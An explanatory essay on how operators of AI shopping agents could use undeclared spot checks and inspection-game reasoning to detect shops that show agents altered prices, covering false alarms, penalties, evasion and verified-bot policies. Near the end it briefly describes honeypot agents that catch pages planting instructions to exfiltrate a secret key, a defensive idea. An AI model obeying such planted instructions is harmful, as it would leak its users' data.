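A shop can require an agent to sign before showing it anything, by sending the 403 response on the suitcase page rather than at the checkout. Lohe and Allen describe planned Cloudflare rules that would admit agents registered with Visa or Mastercard to shops that block most other automated traffic. At such a shop, an undeclared agent may never see the $200 price. If the shop asks it to sign, it can sign or leave. Returning in disguise would undermine the trust it needs at the checkout.

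The shop can only make this demand of visitors it suspects, so an agent in its user's own browser may never receive it.

A shop may also treat a late declaration as an admission that the agent was hiding. It might cancel the order or block the operator's other users. The agent has a reasonable defence if it gave no false name, answered when asked and identified itself before buying anything. The defence is weaker if the agent opened 500 pages first, because the shop had to handle that traffic without knowing whom to contact. It fails if the agent had accepted terms that required it to identify itself throughout. Operators could reduce the risk of a dispute by publishing their policy, so that shops know agents may browse without identifying themselves and can object.

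### Where two-stage declaration works

The method suits purchases where anyone can see the price and the agent needs an account only at the end, if at all:

| Task | Does the method work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a suitcase at a posted price | Yes | The agent can compare the same item's price minutes apart |
| Booking a hotel room | Often | Prices are usually public, but member rates and taxes can change the total |
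| Buying a plane ticket | Only partly | The agent can choose a flight undeclared, but fares may change before it pays |
| Ordering from a members-only shop | No | The agent has to log in before it sees a price |
| Getting an insurance quote | Rarely | The price depends on details that the customer gives first |
| Researching an article | No | The agent never reaches a step where it would declare itself |

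Declaring only at some steps also works only if the shop doesn't recognise the agent while the agent is reading its pages. This makes the approach most useful to agents in users' own browsers and to small operators whose rented servers don't stand out.

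## Undeclared spot checks as a deterrent

An operator whose agents always declare themselves can still find out whether a shop treats them worse than people. It can occasionally fetch a page again with an undeclared browser and compare the two copies. Most pages go unchecked, so a spot check seldom helps the user whose agent opened the page. The checks mainly deter shops from serving agents altered content, because a shop can't tell which of its apparently human visitors are checking on it.

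At the suitcase shop, it would go like this:

1. Agent.example's agent signs its request, and the shop sends the suitcase page.
2. The operator's software selects one page view in 200 at random.
3. If it selects this one, an ordinary browser on a home connection in the same region opens the page within seconds, without cookies.
4. The software compares the suitcase's price and other facts in the two copies.
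5. If they differ, the operator repeats the check before accusing anybody.

Unlike signing only at the checkout, this also works for agents that research an article and never reach a checkout.

### Microsoft's checks in 2007

Nobody appears to run spot checks for AI agents yet. Zychlinski suggested that security services build crawlers that vary their fingerprints to expose cloaking, but left doing so on a large scale to future work. Tirith, an open-source tool for developers, fetches a page under several user-agent strings and compares the results with the copy sent to Chrome. But changing the string alone wouldn't expose a site that checks signatures.

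Search engines have more experience with undeclared checks. In 2007, Microsoft's Live Search sent out a bot that didn't identify itself and compared the pages it received with those sent to the company's declared crawler, MSNbot. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System* describes the problems this caused. The bot often posed as somebody who had clicked on a search result, so site owners found baffling search terms in their logs. It also downloaded advertisements, which inflated their view counts.

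Many site owners wanted to block the bot, but Microsoft asked them not to and warned that blocking it could get a site removed from the search index. *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2007) quotes one site owner who answered that the bot came from Microsoft's own addresses, so anyone who wanted to cloak could easily recognise it.

That December, Microsoft promised to stop distorting sites' statistics and to use only relevant search terms, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Live Search's Spam Fake Referrals Were Cloaking Tests, Says Microsoft* (2007). It also offered manual reviews to sites that believed it had penalised them unfairly. Microsoft reported a significant fall in spam after its autumn update, but didn't say how much of the fall was due to the checks.

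### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether somebody obeys a rule they would profit from breaking, as in tax audits or arms control. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a simple version, which fits the suitcase shop if every check works perfectly.

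Suppose overcharging earns the shop $2 per view and getting caught costs it $2,000. A check costs the operator 5 cents, and catching the shop is worth $5 to it. For a single page view, the results are:

| | Operator checks | Operator doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Shop overcharges | Shop loses $1,998, operator gains $4.95 | Shop gains $2, operator gains nothing |
| Shop is honest | Shop gains nothing, operator loses 5 cents | Neither gains anything |

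In the game's only equilibrium, the operator and the shop both choose at random. If the operator never checked, the shop would overcharge, which would make checking worthwhile. If the operator checked every view, the shop would be honest and the checks would waste money. The operator checks 0.1% of views, because 0.1% of $2,000 equals the shop's $2 gain. The shop overcharges on 1% of views, because 1% of $5 equals the cost of a check.

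Raising the penalty lets the operator check less often but doesn't change how often the shop overcharges. If the penalty doubles to $4,000, the operator can halve its checks to 0.05%, and the shop still overcharges on 1% of views.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of players who copy their more successful peers, and found that large penalties did suppress cheating. But when inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference. If cheating started out rare, inspecting brought inspectors no net benefit, so they stopped and cheating took over. The simulation is abstract, but the same could happen with AI agents. Nobody has documented secret overcharging of agents on a live site, so an operator has little commercial reason to start checking for it.

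### Random and secret checks

An operator can avoid the paradox by committing to a check rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who announces a random schedule and follows it, using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds can be verified. The inspected party then obeys the rules while inspections remain. Agent.example could announce that it checks 0.5% of page views and keep checking at that rate in months when it finds nothing. An outside auditor could confirm that it follows the schedule.

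The operator can publish the rate of checks, but it has to keep secret when each check happens and which browser makes it. Suppose the operator can make only one check of the suitcase shop in three days, and the shop wants to overcharge agents on one of those days. The shop would earn $300 if the check falls on a different day, and lose $900 if it falls on the same day.

If the shop can't recognise the check and the operator picks the day at random, overcharging succeeds two times in three. Averaged over all attempts, the shop gains $200 per attempt from its successes and loses $300 per attempt from its failures, so it does better to stay honest.

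If the shop can recognise the check, it can wait until the check is over to overcharge safely. The operator should check on the first day with probability 1/6, on the second with 1/6 and on the third with 2/3, according to von Stengel's formula, because a late check leaves fewer safe days. The shop still gets a safe day one time in three, which is worth $100 on average. A larger penalty would reduce this gain but never eliminate it.

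Microsoft's tool had a similar weakness. It stopped visiting sites where it hadn't found cloaking, so a site could have passed the test and started cloaking afterwards.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *N* be the number of altered page views, *c* the share of views that the operator checks, and *d* the chance that a check reveals the difference. An altered view goes undiscovered with probability 1 − *cd*. If the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one reveals the difference is:

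1 − (1 − *cd*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If a website serves 1,000 altered views and the operator checks 0.5% of them, with a 60% chance that each check detects the alteration, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.997<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 95%. The operator makes only about five extra fetches for those 1,000 views.

At $2 per view, the shop gains $2,000. To deter it, the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, has to exceed $2,000. The penalty itself therefore has to exceed $2,000 divided by 0.95, or about $2,100. The table shows how this changes with the number of altered views:

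| Altered views | Chance of discovery | Shop's gain | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | $20 | More than $676 |
| 100 | 26.0% | $200 | More than $771 |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | $2,000 | More than $2,104 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | $20,000 | More than $20,000 |

A fixed fine of $2,100 would deter the shop from altering 100 pages but not 10,000, because the gain grows with every altered page and the chance of discovery can't exceed 100%. The penalty therefore has to grow with the scale of the overcharging, or the operator has to stop the overcharging early. If the operator acted on the first successful check, the overcharging would end after an average of 333 views, and any penalty above $667 would be enough to deter the shop.

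The formula overestimates how well the checks work if the operator always uses the same browser. A shop that can recognise that browser will defeat every check, so the operator needs to use a variety of browsers.

### False alarms

Suppose the operator runs 10,000 checks on honest pages, and in 2% of them the two fetches differ for innocent reasons, such as a price change between them. That produces 200 false alarms. If the operator also runs 20 checks on altered pages and 60% of them detect the alteration, it gets 12 real alarms. Only 12 of the 212 alarms, or 5.7%, are real, so accusing a shop after a single alarm would usually be unfair.

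Repeating the check helps a great deal. If each repeat has the same chances as the first check, the numbers fall like this:

| Alarms in a row | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 12 | 5.7% |
| Two | 4 | 7.2 | 64% |
| Three | 0.08 | 4.3 | 98% |

Requiring three alarms in a row before an accusation gives the operator more certainty, but it also means missing more dishonest shops. A check of an altered page then leads to an accusation only 21.6% of the time. The chance of accusing a shop that alters 1,000 pages falls from 95% to 66%, and the penalty needed to deter it rises to about $3,030.

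Repeating a check helps less when a difference has an innocent cause that persists. For example, a shop may show one visitor the same test price for days, or charge more in one region. The operator should start each repeat with new cookies and include a duplicate control request. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1.7 million pages in which even identical setups received different results.

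*The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019) shows how much care a good comparison takes. The researchers opened each site from four networks simultaneously and repeated every combination of browser and network five times. They also replaced the browser's random-number function with a predictable one, so that pages wouldn't vary by chance after loading. A spot checker could copy the first two precautions, but the third might allow a site to detect that the visitor wasn't an ordinary customer.

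The 2% rate is realistic only if the operator compares similar clients or checks a few specific facts. Even when both of Zhang's clients received the main content, 17.3% of the simple program's copies were missing more than a tenth of the browser's sentences and numerical facts. An exact comparison would be even worse. Google (2008) suggested in its guidance on cloaking using a hash to check that Googlebot and users receive identical files, but a new advertisement or a clock on a modern shop's page would change the hash.

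In Google's 2016 cloaking study, Invernizzi and colleagues did better with a trained classifier, which caught 82% of cloaked pages and misclassified 0.9% of honest ones. At that rate, checking 10,000 honest pages would still produce 90 false alarms.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can produce false alarms, and assumes that the inspector announces its procedure in advance. An operator could likewise publish how many alarms it requires before it responds, and what the response will be.

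The shop should then have a chance to reply before any penalty. Agent.example could send it the two prices and the approximate time, and allow two weeks for an explanation. The shop might explain that it was testing prices at random, which the operator could verify with more checks. But the shop can't fully examine the evidence without seeing the checking browser's address and fingerprint, and those would help it recognise the next check. An independent reviewer could examine the full records on the shop's behalf instead.

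### Who could check, and what they could do about it

Four kinds of checker are plausible, each with a different penalty available:

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | It already has the page the agent received | It may not want to embarrass a business partner | Warn users, or stop sending agents to the shop |
| A body shared by several operators | It can combine evidence and publish results | It needs funding and the operators' cooperation | Public findings that many agents act on |
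| A consumer regulator | It has legal powers | It can probably examine only a few shops | Legal enforcement, if the shop broke the law |
| Users' own browsers | They are real customers' browsers | Users have to consent, and their data needs protection | Warnings to other users, and lost sales |

An operator's strongest penalty is to stop sending customers. Suppose agent.example brings the suitcase shop 2,000 visits a week, and one in 15 leads to a sale on which the shop earns $50 at its honest price. A week's suspension would cost the shop about $6,700. Overcharging for a week would earn it $4,000. Even under the three-alarm rule, it would also lead to an accusation 88% of the time. The expected penalty is therefore about $5,900, which is more than the shop would gain, so the threat is an effective deterrent.

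Spot checks work less well for a small operator that makes only 20 visits a week to the shop. At a checking rate of 0.5%, it would check the shop about once every ten weeks, and a week's suspension would cost the shop only $67. The operator could check more pages, but pooling its results with other operators in a shared body would probably work better. If several operators then suspended the shop together, the penalty would be larger, but a mistaken suspension would also do more damage. When the evidence is weak, it is safer to warn users and let them decide.

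Suspension also hurts users if the shop's inflated price is still the lowest, and it gives large operators a power they could misuse. Microsoft threatened to remove sites merely for blocking its checks, including sites that only wanted accurate statistics.

Regulators can impose penalties that don't depend on how many customers an operator sends. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), which is still in force, requires national consumer authorities to have the power to make test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity", according to the European Parliament's summary. An authority could use this power to buy a suitcase through a declared agent and again as an ordinary customer. The power to investigate doesn't make a higher price for agents illegal, so the authority would still have to show that the shop had broken a consumer law.

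For *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, researchers built a browser extension called $heriff. When a shopper highlighted a price, the extension sent the page's address to 14 computers around the world, which downloaded the page and sent back the prices shown. An operator could reverse this arrangement by having volunteers' browsers open pages that its agents had visited. These browsers would need a clean session, because a volunteer's login or cookies could change the price and reveal her shopping habits.

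Intermediaries could also do the checking. A company like Cloudflare passes on a shop's pages to both agents and people, so it could compare what each receives without sending extra requests. But the shops are its customers, and they may not want to pay for a service that investigates them.

### How a shop could evade the checks

The simplest way for a site to evade a spot check is to recognise the checker, either from fingerprints like those Wang and colleagues studied or from its IP address. One of the cloaking programs in the 2016 study came with a blacklist of 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies. Other sites waited for the visitor to click before showing the hidden content. A check that only loads the page would miss this, but a check that clicks gives the site more behaviour to examine.

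The shop could also use timing to spot checks. If a declared agent opens the page of an unpopular suitcase and what looks like a person opens it three seconds later, the second visitor may well be a check. The shop could show $230 to everybody who opens that page in the next minute. The two copies would match, and hardly any real customers would see the higher price. The operator could wait an hour before checking, but it would get more false alarms because the price is more likely to change for legitimate reasons in an hour than in three seconds.

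Altering pages rarely is less effective than it seems. A shop that overcharges one agent in ten takes ten times as long to earn its $2,000, but by then it has still altered 1,000 pages, so the chance that at least one check has revealed a difference is the same 95%. The difference is harder to reproduce, though, because nine of every ten later checks find an unaltered page.

The operator can respond by counting differences over many checks instead of requiring three in a row. In 500 comparisons, an honest shop whose prices differ 2% of the time would produce about 10 differences, and the shop that overcharges one agent in ten would produce about 40. The operator can also look at the direction of the differences, because a random price test should favour the agent about as often as the undeclared browser, whereas overcharging mostly raises the agent's price.

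Zychlinski also suggests honeypot agents, which can detect some attacks without comparing pages. They look like ordinary agents but raise an alarm when a site tries to make them use or send data they shouldn't. Such an agent could carry a worthless secret key and report any page with instructions to send it. This would catch attempted theft without an undeclared visit, but it wouldn't catch a false price.

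### Promises to declare all traffic

An operator that promises to identify all its automated traffic breaks that promise with its first undeclared spot check. A good purpose doesn't excuse this, because shops rely on such promises when they decide which visitors to trust.

To be approved under Cloudflare's *Verified bots* policy, a bot must identify itself honestly and behave well, which includes following robots.txt and not evading site owners' preferences. Cloudflare can remove a service whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose. The policy doesn't exempt undeclared checks.

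An operator probably couldn't protect itself by arguing that its checking browser is a separate service that never applied for approval. The policy does apply to individual bots, and Cloudflare sometimes separates a company's services. Lee explains that Cloudflare's own URL Scanner qualified as a verified bot because it always signs with its own key, although the browser service it runs on didn't qualify. But Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity's declared bots lost their approval because of undeclared traffic that Cloudflare attributed to the company, and a spot check could look just like that traffic in a shop's logs.

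Cloudflare accused Perplexity of visiting sites that had refused its bots, whereas a spot check only reopens a page that the shop has just sent to a declared agent. The checker can also obey the rules that apply to that agent, as Microsoft's undeclared bot did by following the copy of robots.txt that MSNbot had fetched.

Google's crawlers offer a partial model for an exemption, since sites already tolerate special rules for safety and quality checks. Google says its Google-Safety crawler ignores robots.txt when it looks for abuse such as malware, and another crawler, Pageburst, does so when it examines the pages behind advertisements. AdsBot ignores rules addressed to all bots, with the publisher's permission. But all three crawlers identify themselves, so they aren't a precedent for hiding who is visiting.

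The most honest solution is for the operator to promise less. Agent.example could state that its agents declare every request they make for users, and that it also makes undeclared checks, numbering at most 1% of those requests. A verification programme could accept this if the checks covered only public pages that the agent had already received, obeyed the same robots.txt rules, and never logged in, clicked on advertisements or placed an order. An auditor would also have to keep a record of every check, so that a shop could ask whether a suspicious visit was one of them.

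A shop that disliked these terms could refuse the operator's agents. If many shops did, the operator would have to either lose access or stop the checks, and a small operator would probably stop the checks. The operator could instead leave the checks to an independent body and truthfully promise to declare all its own traffic. But if the operator pays that body and chooses which pages it visits, a shop could reasonably regard the checks as the operator's own, so the body would need to choose the pages itself.
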